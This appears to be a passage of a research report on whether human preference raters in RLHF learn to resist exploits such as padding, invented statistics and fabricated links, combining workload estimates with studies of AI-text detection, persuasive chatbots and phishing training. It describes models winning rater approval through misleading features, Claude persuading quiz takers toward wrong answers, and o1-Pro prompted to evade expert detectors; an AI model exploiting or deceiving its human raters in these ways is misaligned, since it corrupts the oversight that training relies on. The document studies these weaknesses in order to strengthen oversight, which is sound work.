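Working hours show what a rater could encounter in principle. Published datasets provide a rough check, since dividing the number of comparisons by the number of raters gives the average workload. Some papers also show how unevenly the work was spread.

WebGPT's data came from 56 contractors, and the top five supplied about half of it. If those five also made half of the 21,548 comparisons, they made about 2,155 each. That is roughly 360 hours of work, or a little over 12 weeks at 29 hours a week. The other 51 would have averaged about 211 comparisons, or 35 hours. However, the "half" refers to all the data, including 6,209 demonstrations in which contractors answered questions themselves. If the top five concentrated on demonstrations, they made fewer comparisons than estimated here.

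The typical contractor may have fallen below the average of 211. Nakano and colleagues sent questionnaires to everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, once for demonstrations and twice for comparisons. They received 41 sets of ratings across the three rounds, or about 14 per round, and some people answered more than once. Unless many contractors ignored the questionnaire, a large part of the 56 had done fewer than 32 tasks of the relevant kind when it went out. If 2% of comparisons contained the exploit, a contractor would meet it less than once, on average, in 32 comparisons.

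InstructGPT's raters probably had a workload somewhere in between. About 40 contractors ranked answers to roughly 33,000 prompts for the reward model's training data, or around 830 rankings each if they shared the work equally.

Anthropic's early work relied on a few people even more heavily. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data, and chose whom to keep working with from this group. The helpfulness datasets grew to about 118,000 comparisons. If 20 people had made 80% of them, they would have averaged about 4,720 each. The true average could be lower, because the researchers later hired other people and did not keep the group fixed, or higher, because the datasets leave out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest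 preference. In another 44,000 comparisons, workers were asked to pick the more harmful answer, which gave them little practice in judging which answer was better.

Some newer datasets spread the work over far more people than these older projects did. The original HelpSteer (2023) used about 200 US annotators for 37,120 samples, or about 186 samples each, although they scored answers individually instead of comparing them. Its 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five people. That makes between 121,000 and 202,000 individual judgments, or only 19 to 32 per annotator. The true average was somewhat higher, because Wang and colleagues dropped comparisons that annotators disagreed on strongly or that any annotator had marked as invalid.

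| Raters | Comparisons each | Encounters each at a 2% share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022), about 20 most prolific | 4,720 | 94 |
| WebGPT, top five | 2,155 | 43 |
| InstructGPT, average of about 40 | 830 | 17 |
| WebGPT, average of the other 51 | 211 | 4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, average of over 6,400 | 19–32 | 0.4–0.6 |

An annotator with the average HelpSteer3-Preference workload would have a 52–68% chance of never meeting the exploit. Some annotators probably did much more than the average here too. But even if a tenth of them had done half of the work, they would have made only about 95 to 158 judgments each, enough to meet the exploit two or three times. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, managed these annotators, who may also have compared answers on other projects, so their total experience could be much greater than their contribution to this dataset.

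Large pools have advantages. Wang and colleagues recruited people with relevant degrees, programming experience or fluency in particular languages, and they could compare several independent opinions on each item. But when more people share the same amount of work, each person encounters much less repetition, which leaves less opportunity for individual adaptation.

Ordinary users who rate answers now and then encounter the exploit least often. Someone who compares two answers once a week makes 52 comparisons a year and, if the exploit appears in 2% of them, sees it about once. Such a person may learn a good deal about a chatbot's habits by using it every day, but very little of that learning could come from rating.

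A handful of heavy contributors can supply most of the data, so a developer might care less about the typical rater than about the typical comparison. If raters adapted to an exploit after 20 encounters, a number chosen only for illustration, and the exploit appeared in 2% of comparisons, adapting would take 1,000 comparisons. WebGPT's top five raters would each have made about 1,155 more after that point, together 27% of the project's comparisons. Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers would have made 63% of the helpfulness comparisons after adapting, on the generous assumption that they made 80% of them overall. In HelpSteer3-Preference, none of the comparisons would come from raters who had adapted, even if a tenth of the annotators did half the work. A project could thus get most of its data from experienced raters even though most of its raters were beginners, while another with thousands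 of raters could get almost none of its data from experienced ones.

Raters may not learn to resist an exploit even if they meet it often. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which the researchers describe as probably among the simplest lies to expose. They had told the workers to reward honesty but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A worker who never clicked the links could see hundreds of them without learning that any were broken. The researchers don't report whether the most prolific workers fell for the links less often than the others.

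## What correction raters receive

The workers who rewarded broken web links had access to a warning about them. Bai and colleagues linked the task to a page of instructions, which explained that the assistant had no internet access and would "very often fabricate websites that do not exist". Some workers may have started before the page existed, or never opened it. Others may have read the warning but failed to apply it to a tidy-looking link. Someone could have shown them the mistake by reviewing the comparison with them.

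### What a rater can learn from each signal

Companies have several ways of telling raters how they are doing. One is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the company mixes into ordinary work.

| Signal | What the rater learns | Does it identify the feature that misled them? |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to the item just judged | Whether this choice was right | Only if the rater can work it out from the two answers |
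| A score on gold questions | How often their choices were right | No |
| Agreement with other raters | How often they sided with the majority | No |
| A reviewer's comment | Whatever the reviewer noticed | Yes, if the reviewer noticed the exploit |
| A revised guideline | What to look for from now on | Perhaps, but not which of their own choices it misled |
| Acceptance, rejection or removal | Whether the company was satisfied | No |

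A rater who is told only which answer was better may not learn why. In the bread example, a rater told that B was better could conclude that the developer wants short answers, or dislikes headings, or that salt doesn't feed yeast. Suppose eight explanations fit, and each further correction rules out half of the wrong ones. The rater would need three or four more corrections to identify the right one. Real answers make this harder, because length, headings and confidence often occur together. A reviewer could give the explanation directly by writing that salt slows yeast down and that the confident tone hid the mistake.

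A rater can have a high accuracy score and still fall for a rare exploit every time. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy. If the company measured this with gold questions, and 2% of them contained a particular exploit, a rater who missed all of those but made no other mistakes would score 98% and pass.

Guidelines help raters resist an exploit only if they cover it. Futurism describes safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, for contractors of the data company Surge AI, which cover topics such as medical advice and hate speech. Rules about what a model may say on medicine won't help a rater notice that a medical answer is padded. Other instructions do name an exploit. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on an OpenAI project called Lily check that ChatGPT's responses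 are not too sycophantic. Those contractors know to look for flattery, but they could still miss it when it is subtle.

### Somebody has to find the exploit first

Correcting a rater requires knowing which answer was better. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting preferences from ordinary users, notes that preference data often have no true label to check against. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for work with no objective test, such as financial analysis or advertising copy. Contractors at Mercor use such rubrics to grade an AI system's attempts at tasks like drafting a legal brief, according to Fortune (2026). A rubric lets a reviewer point to a specific fault, such as a missing argument, but it covers only the faults its writers foresaw.

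Raters therefore receive no correction on a new exploit until someone notices it, perhaps a researcher, an unusually knowledgeable rater or an annoyed user. Until then, raters could see it hundreds of times without being corrected, and reviewers might praise them for choosing responses that use it.

Once an exploit is known, a company can write gold questions about it, for example by inserting an invented statistic into a sound answer so that the better version is known. But by then the developer may bypass the raters, as with the length penalties described earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests length-controlled evaluation to counter raters' preference for long answers, and fact-checking or expert labels to counter their trust in fluent mistakes. It also recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, which could give existing raters some feedback, but it recommends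 them for labels that change over time. *Users as Annotators* lists two common responses to poor annotations, retraining the annotators and filtering out the bad data. Filtering can protect the model from those annotations, but the rater will repeat the mistake because filtering doesn't correct it.

### Agreement as a substitute for the right answer

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can compare raters with one another. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work, mostly through Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. Some treated the most common label as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Others checked submissions against answers they had written themselves. Most were commissioning research and few were collecting preference comparisons, so the study shows that some people judge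 raters by the most common label, but not how common this is in RLHF.

Suppose five raters compare the two answers about bread, and four pick the confident one. The majority's choice becomes the official answer. The fifth rater, who knew about yeast, gets a mark against them, while the other four are told they were right. If the fifth rater wants to keep the job, it makes sense to start picking answers like A.

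How often this happens depends on how many raters the exploit fools. The table below covers one rater in a group of five, assuming the other four judge independently.

| Chance that the exploit fools each of the other four | Chance that the majority contradicts a rater who resists it | Chance that the majority contradicts a rater who falls for it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 65% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
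| 60% | 48% | 18% |
| 80% | 82% | 3% |

Feedback based on agreement pushes raters to resist an exploit when it fools fewer than half of them, but to accept it when it fools more than half. It therefore works best on the less common mistakes, which do less damage to the reward model. Real raters are also less independent than the table assumes, since an unusually persuasive answer tends to persuade most of them.

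Raters who resist an exploit can lose future work if their answers are rejected. Some of the people Rothschild and colleagues interviewed hired only workers whose approval ratings from earlier jobs met a minimum, which ranged from 95% to 99%. With a 99% minimum, two rejections in a hundred tasks would disqualify a worker.

High agreement doesn't show that raters are judging well, either. The InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group may have agreed more because its members saw the same merits in the answers or because they shared the same weaknesses.

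The majority verdict can also depend on which annotators are included. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. On those prompts, the same judgment could count as a mistake before the removal and as correct afterwards.

Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations and choices. Workers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to identify. The comparisons also kept changing because the models were updated frequently. The researchers concluded that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation, and they worked without sophisticated quality controls.

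### Close contact at the laboratories

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers nevertheless messaged their main raters, a group of around 30 regular workers, every day on Slack to give guidance and discuss difficult cases. Because the group was so small, a single message about a newly discovered exploit could have reached everyone who did the high-priority work.

However, Bai and colleagues chose these workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not for their choices between answers. They later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers' on about 320 items and agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers describe this comparison as a retrospective check and don't report going over the items with the workers.

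OpenAI trained InstructGPT's raters when they joined, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. But raters have no reason to ask about a successful exploit, because it leaves them satisfied with the response.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues gave new contractors a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. The final agreement rate was 74% between researchers and raters and 73% among raters, with a tie against a preference counting as half an agreement. A typical rater would have differed from the researchers on the equivalent of 26 items in 100. If an exploit appeared in 2% of comparisons, only about two of the 100 would have contained it.

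Not all 26 disagreements would have been mistakes by the rater. In an earlier project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues monitored agreement rates, but they don't say whether anyone told raters which items they had judged differently, or why. If nobody did, the monitoring gave raters no correction.

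WebGPT also gave raters a way to correct themselves. For most of the project, one comparison in ten required them to rate the answers' references and mark how well each claim was supported before giving a final verdict. One of the five most prolific contractors, with an estimated 2,155 comparisons, would have done this about 216 times. If 2% of comparisons contained the exploit, it would have appeared in about four of those 216. A rater who looks for the source of an impressive statistic and finds none has corrected themselves without a reviewer's help. Checking references would do little to correct an unjustified preference for bullet points.

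Some newer projects give raters most of their feedback at the start. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors hired by Salesforce scored five recorded sessions on eight dimensions, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator. They then scored 209 sessions on their own. A meeting like this can clear up an ambiguous rubric, but the moderator can't warn raters about an exploit that nobody has seen yet.

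### Training, time limits and review at the vendors

Workers at the companies that supply raters describe much less support. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training, though that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". Nearly half were assigned such tasks every week (20% several times a day and 26% several times a week), and another 37% at least once a month. Only 15% called their training highly effective, and 36% called it ineffective.

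The respondents also got little usable feedback. Half found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. One worker who had used several platforms said rejections came without a reason and asked how anyone could improve that way. A worker at the vendor Telus received a weekly score on quality-control tasks but no training for the more complicated ones. An AI fact-checker in Florida described hastily written instructions that went through three or four revisions in a row, which would make it hard to learn a stable standard.

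Feedback can also come from someone who knows less than the rater. A business specialist on Scale AI's platform Outlier had a response marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. The specialist could appeal, but managers often advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks instead. A specialist who follows that advice may learn what reviewers like without getting better at judging answers. Scale AI has since promised clearer communication in *Our commitment to contributors*, which it says responds to feedback from Outlier's users.

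Raters working under time limits can lose pay if they take longer to correct themselves. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker explained that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five. Checking a suspicious claim may therefore halve a rater's hourly pay. Because of the limits, a third of respondents frequently skipped tasks or passed them on every week. This can prevent bad judgments, but the rater never finds out what was wrong with the difficult answer.

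It has become harder for some raters to hand a task to someone else. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to leave specialized answers to people with the expertise to rate them, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who does this can judge the tone and layout of a medical answer but may be unable to tell that its central claim is false.

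Larger projects often add a layer of reviewers, but their corrections don't necessarily go back to the rater. On the Mercor project that 凤凰网 described, people later in the pipeline reviewed the prompts and criteria that Katya and her colleagues wrote, and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. If reviewers only fix the items, the data improve but the raters don't learn from their mistakes.

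Some raters receive comments on their work. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, include reviewers who write feedback on other contractors' work. They also look for contractors who use AI to do their tasks. According to an internal document, reviewers must not tell these contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the same information after honest mistakes would be harmful, because a rater who trusted a persuasive but wrong answer needs to know exactly what showed it was wrong.

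Gold questions create a similar conflict. If a company explains the answers, raters can pass them on, and the company has to write new questions. If it keeps the answers secret, it can still use the questions to test raters but not to teach them.

Contractors also teach each other informally. In Slack channels connected with the OpenAI work, people post examples of text and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. These discussions could help raters recognize common features of AI writing, but the people answering may not know whether AI wrote the text, so raters can just as easily learn mistaken rules.

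### How many encounters end in correction

By the earlier estimates, a rater encounters an exploit 42 times in a 12-week project and 181 times in a year of uninterrupted comparisons. If somebody checks 5% of comparisons and explains them to the rater, the rater would be corrected on about two of those encounters in the project and nine in the year.

The 5% is an assumption. WebGPT's most prolific contractors would have received explanations for about 4.6% of their estimated workload if the researchers had explained all 100 shared comparisons. The Salesforce raters discussed five of the 214 sessions they scored, or 2.3%.

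The number of corrections a rater receives also varies a good deal around the average by chance. If the company picks comparisons to check at random, about 12% of raters with 42 encounters would receive no correction on the exploit, and another 26% only one. WebGPT's less active contractors averaged about four encounters each, so each would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of receiving even one correction.

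This assumes that reviewers recognize the exploit. If it fools them 60% of the time, the two corrected encounters in the project fall to less than one. A fooled reviewer would tell a rater who chose the bad answer that the choice was right.

Closer supervision would give raters more corrections but take more of reviewers' time. The next table assumes that reviewers always notice the exploit and spend ten minutes on each item, the average for WebGPT's raters.

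| Comparisons checked and explained | Corrected encounters in a 12-week project | Corrected encounters in a year | Reviewing time per rater in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 2 | 3.5 hours |
| 5% | 2 | 9 | 17 hours |
| 20% | 8 | 36 | 70 hours |
| 50% | 21 | 91 | 174 hours |

Most reviewing time goes to comparisons that don't contain the exploit. If 2% of comparisons contain it, a reviewer who picks items at random has to explain 1,000 of them to produce 20 corrected encounters, which takes about 167 hours. If the company already knows what the exploit looks like, it can search a rater's past work for 20 examples and go through them in a little over three hours. The rater would get more correction in that afternoon than from two years of random checks at 5%. The company can't do this for an exploit that nobody has identified.

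A company could also warn raters before they make the mistake. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) suggests telling raters about a model's known limitations and showing them new examples of its behavior as training changes it. The paper cautions that the examples must be representative, because a selective set could steer raters towards whatever labels the developer wanted. Examples of exploits carry the same risk, so a set about padding should also include long answers that deserved to win.

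## What people learn with correction and without it

By the estimates above, a rater might receive two corrections on an exploit in a 12-week project. How much those corrections help depends on how fast people learn from a correction and whether they learn anything from the many uncorrected encounters.

No published experiment seems to have trained preference raters against one exploit and then followed their choices. The nearest recent work is *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a preliminary study that tests whether an AI-literacy intervention helps people who solve analytical problems with a sycophantic model. Its participants use the model's answers for their own work, whereas a rater chooses between answers to someone else's question. Most of the useful evidence comes from other tasks where people can repeat the same mistake: telling AI text from human text, dealing with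 a persuasive chatbot, and handling fraudulent email.

### Seventeen corrected pairs

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages continued the same original text, but a person had written one and GPT-4o the other. Participants said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were, from 1 to 7. Each participant judged 17 scored pairs, plus three attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end.

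Participants with immediate feedback answered correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it and 50% for random guessing. Only the feedback group improved with practice. Their log-odds of answering correctly (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose by 0.053 per trial. The other group's log-odds changed by −0.012 per trial, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

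If the feedback group was right 65.1% of the time halfway through, that slope corresponds to a rise from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last, 16 steps later, a gain of roughly 19 percentage points. The confidence interval for the slope (0.027 to 0.079) is consistent with gains of 10 to 28 points. The 55% starting figure is plausible, since the group without feedback averaged about the same.

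However, the slope describes change within individuals, as estimated by a statistical model that holds other factors constant, such as a participant's confidence and education. Averages across a varied group usually change somewhat less. The model also assumes steady learning, but scores rose and fell from one pair to the next. Extending the line for another 17 pairs would give an accuracy of about 88%, but nobody tested whether people keep learning at that rate.

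Feedback also made participants rely less on readability. Both groups found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the human passage was more readable. With feedback, they were still 3.4 times higher, so seventeen corrections had weakened the mistaken assumption but not eliminated it.

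The feedback group learned to give readability less weight when deciding who wrote a passage, but they still found the AI passages as readable as the other group did. A rater in the same position might keep rewarding smooth writing.

Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most confident. Those who chose the top of the confidence scale were right less than half the time, whereas confident participants in the feedback group did well. The two groups were about equally confident on average, so feedback had not simply made people more cautious. Confident participants in both groups also answered faster. If raters behave the same way, those without feedback will spend less time on the judgments they are most likely to get wrong.

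Like preference raters, participants in the experiment had to choose between two texts side by side. Each pair contained exactly one human text, so nobody could score better by becoming more suspicious of every text. The feedback group therefore improved at telling human texts from the others, which adaptation requires.

In other respects, the participants had a much easier job than raters. Every pair contained what they were trying to learn, and they received a correction after each one. A rater who receives nine corrections on an exploit in a year would need almost two years to collect 17. Participants also had only one model's style to learn. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the skill would have lasted a month.

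Brief training before the task seems to help less. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Clark, August and colleagues gave crowd workers one of three kinds of training before they judged texts. Some read about which cues to trust and which to ignore, some saw examples with explanations, and some compared a correctly labeled pair. Accuracy rose in all three groups, but the effect was significant only for the training with examples. Dibia (2026) reports in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The texts came from GPT-3 and the task was different, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Czech results. Still, the experiment suggests that vendors warning raters about an exploit should show them examples as well as describe it in a guideline.

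### Experts who had no feedback

Some people are very good at recognizing AI text without being corrected during the study. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine annotators through Upwork to judge whether a person or an AI model had written each of a series of nonfiction articles, half of which were AI-written. Five annotators often used AI for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. The other four either did not use AI or used it only for other purposes. In a set of 60 articles, they labeled 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

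The researchers chose the experts for their performance, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that exposure alone can teach people. In a pilot with five annotators, one person who edited AI text every day did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people who frequently used AI, had edited its output and worked as writers or editors. The recruits first judged five articles that most of the original annotators had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles, where they needed an overall score of at least 90%. Four reached it and joined the annotator from the pilot.

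Six of the ten recruits didn't qualify, despite having much the same background as those who did. Russell and colleagues used this procedure to find the upper limit of human performance. It suits that purpose, but it can't show how well a typical frequent user would do.

After qualifying on the first 60 articles, the experts judged another 240, and their majority vote was wrong on only one, so luck in the selection doesn't explain their results either. They clearly had a skill, but the study can't show where it came from. People who are sensitive to style may be more likely to become editors, and might have recognized AI text easily after seeing very little of it. To find out whether exposure caused the skill, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they began working with AI.

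Even if exposure did teach the experts to recognize AI writing, they had probably seen many correctly labeled examples before the study began. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so each draft is a labeled example. This makes editing AI text a good way to learn what it looks like.

Preference raters have the same advantage in learning how a model writes, because they usually know that both answers came from a model. They might become very good at recognizing phrases it uses often, but that skill wouldn't let them identify which answer contains an invented statistic.

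### An expert who stopped noticing

Annotator 3's results show how quickly a useful skill can fail when the model changes. The table compares Annotator 3 with the other four experts on the five sets of articles, each with 30 written by AI and 30 by humans.

| AI articles in the set | Caught by Annotator 3 | Caught by the other four, on average | Human articles the other four wrongly flagged, on average |
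|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93.3% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| o1-Pro | 16.7% | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| o1-Pro, "humanized" | 0% | 92.5% | 8.3% |

Annotator 3 got 54, 60 and 58 out of 60 articles right on the first three sets, including the human articles, then 35 and 29 on the last two. This annotator would have seemed reliable based on the first three scores alone.

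Annotator 3 had started to treat contractions, slang and other informal language as signs of a human author. The annotator never mentioned formality when explaining decisions about the Claude and paraphrased articles, but did so in two-thirds of the explanations for o1-Pro's articles and 83.3% for the humanized ones. o1-Pro used more informal language, so the rule now led to the wrong answer. Nobody gave the annotators feedback, so Annotator 3 had no way to find this out.

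The humanized articles were a particularly hard test. Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who used it. RLHF can test raters in a similar way without a guidebook, because their choices reveal which features they penalize and which they let through.

The other four experts still caught most of the humanized articles. They relied on different clues. One, for example, paid attention to an article's flow and the purpose of its details, and another to whether the quotations sounded natural. A model can avoid an overused word more easily than it can fix all of these at once.

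Results from another expert, Annotator 2, suggest that some lessons apply mainly to one model. This annotator had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI models overuse. On the Claude set, the annotator missed 20% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. But three other experts who had also never used Claude each caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so what people learn from one model can transfer to another.

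Preference raters who learn to recognize an exploit by its wording may therefore miss it when a new version of the model words it differently. Learning to check whether the cited evidence exists should help more, though Russell and colleagues did not test factual accuracy.

### Why frequent use predicted skill in only one study

Milička and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often people used AI and how well they recognized its writing, whether or not they received feedback. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the experts, unlike the others, frequently used AI for writing.

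The simplest explanation is that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. One of the four annotators who performed near chance used AI daily in a finance and operations job. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts can skim the answer, whereas an editor has to read every sentence and decide what is wrong with it. The Czech questionnaire measured only frequency, so it grouped both kinds of heavy user together.

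The Czech passages were also shorter, at about 100 words, while the English articles were typically 600 to 800. Many of the experts' clues, such as repetitive structure or a vaguely optimistic ending, are hard to find in a single paragraph. GPT-4o's writing may also have different patterns in Czech than in English, so what people had learned from one language may not have helped with the other.

Selection must also explain some of the difference. Russell and colleagues screened out frequent users who were bad at the task, and including them would have weakened the relationship between use and accuracy. Milička and colleagues removed inattentive participants but not inaccurate ones, so their study is better evidence of what most people learn from ordinary exposure, while Russell and colleagues show how good a few people can become.

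Experience with a type of text doesn't seem to be enough either. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers, shown excerpts resembling German academic theses, recognized 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones. Lecturers have read a great deal of student writing, but may have had little practice with texts they knew to be AI-generated.

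Like the editors, preference raters read closely, so they might learn more about a model's style than casual users do. But this may not make them better at rating. Recognizing AI writing is of little use when both answers are AI writing, and some signs of it, such as perfect grammar, aren't faults.

### Learning to distrust a persuasive model

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of false approval, because its participants had to decide whether to believe an argument. The researchers paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted during each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz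 takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding. Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy to 55.1%, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone.

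Quiz takers' compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by 1.58 percentage points per question as the quiz went on. Their compliance with its correct advice fell by 0.45 points per question, a decline that was not statistically significant. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 produced a similar pattern. Compliance with human persuaders didn't change significantly for either kind of advice.

This initially looks like adaptation. The slopes imply that, over the nine steps from the first question to the last, compliance falls by about 14 points for wrong advice and 4 points for correct advice. If half the advice were wrong, accuracy would rise by about 5 points.

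But participants could have produced nearly the same pattern by trusting Claude less in general. Many probably followed the correct advice because they already thought the answer was right, so losing some trust in Claude would rarely change their choice. More of them would have been unsure about the wrong advice. If growing distrust lowered the log-odds of following any advice by the same amount, a fall of 1.58 points for wrong advice would go with a fall of about 0.64 points for correct advice. The measured fall of 0.45 points for correct advice is close to that and, judging by its reported significance, too imprecise to distinguish from it. Participants may have given more correct answers without getting better at telling false arguments from true ones.

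Liu and colleagues also measured compliance after participants had seen through a false argument, meaning that they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After this happened with Claude, overall compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With DeepSeek it was 57.4% compared with 67.0%, and with human persuaders it hardly differed. This suggests that people can correct themselves when they happen to know the answer, and that they are then more suspicious of the model's later advice.

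However, the overall compliance figures combine good and bad advice, so they can't show whether the suspicion was selective. People who confidently resist a false argument may also know more, or trust AI less, than those who don't. Liu and colleagues present all of these analyses as exploratory.

The paper offers one possible reason why compliance fell with the models but not with people. A language model that coded the conversations found far more repeated rhetorical devices in the AI persuaders' messages than in the human ones, and people may resist an argument once they notice its tactics. If that is what happened, participants had learned to recognize a style. Claude presumably used much the same style when it was telling the truth, so resisting the style would also mean rejecting good advice.

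General wariness helps more in a quiz than in preference rating. Someone who distrusts Claude can pick the other answer in a quiz, but in preference rating both answers usually come from a model, so distrusting models gives the rater no reason to prefer either one.

In other studies of AI text, growing suspicion can easily be mistaken for skill. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), participants' judgments moved towards "machine-written" early in a session and then settled. The paper interprets this as improvement through exposure, but participants gave human and AI texts about the same average scores, so they may simply have become more suspicious of every text.

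Something similar happens outside experiments. Dibia studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. Others gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. A rater who learned only the general complaint would mark down formulaic answers whether or not they were correct.

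### Whether corrections last

None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they kept what they had learned. Research on phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, has followed employees for months. Many employers send fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In this report's terms, this is a corrected encounter, because the employee finds out about the mistake immediately and the page often explains how to spot the next phishing email.

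The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed an eight-month randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees received one fake phishing email a month. If they clicked, the control group saw an error page and the other four groups saw different kinds of training. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

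The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Click rates ranged from 1.8% in the least successful campaign to 30.8% in the most successful one, which was about a change in vacation policy. Training seemed to help considerably with one weak email about a login problem, which 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1% of each trained group. With the vacation email, the trained groups did about as badly as the control group. If exploits work the same way, training could help least with the most tempting ones.

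More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. Employees who read through several static pages did worse with each page they completed. Employees chose whether to finish, so these differences may partly reflect who was willing to. Ho and colleagues think employees probably learned something from the interactive exercises, because finishing a static page had no similar benefit.

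The trained groups had 15,332 training sessions between them, or about one per employee in eight months. That is closer to the two corrected encounters a rater might have in 12 weeks than to the 17 that participants in the Czech experiment had in one sitting. The small benefit might therefore reflect how few corrections people received as well as how little attention they paid to them.

Other field studies are no more encouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant and could even make them more vulnerable. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which reports a later experiment, attributes the benefit of training to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the material. Ho and colleagues note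 that in the later experiment, emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as the training. For raters, a reminder might be enough for a surface exploit such as padding, but not for invented evidence, which takes time to check.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined whether people learn from a trick they meet repeatedly. They analyzed 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 university employees in 17 fake phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences and earlier behavior, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

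The estimated increase in repeat clicking was 11.1 points when the next email used exactly the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and 4.1 points when it used none of them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if employees had learned to recognize the trick. The increase almost disappeared after training pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and gave clear advice on reporting suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs in the original email slightly increased repeat clicking.

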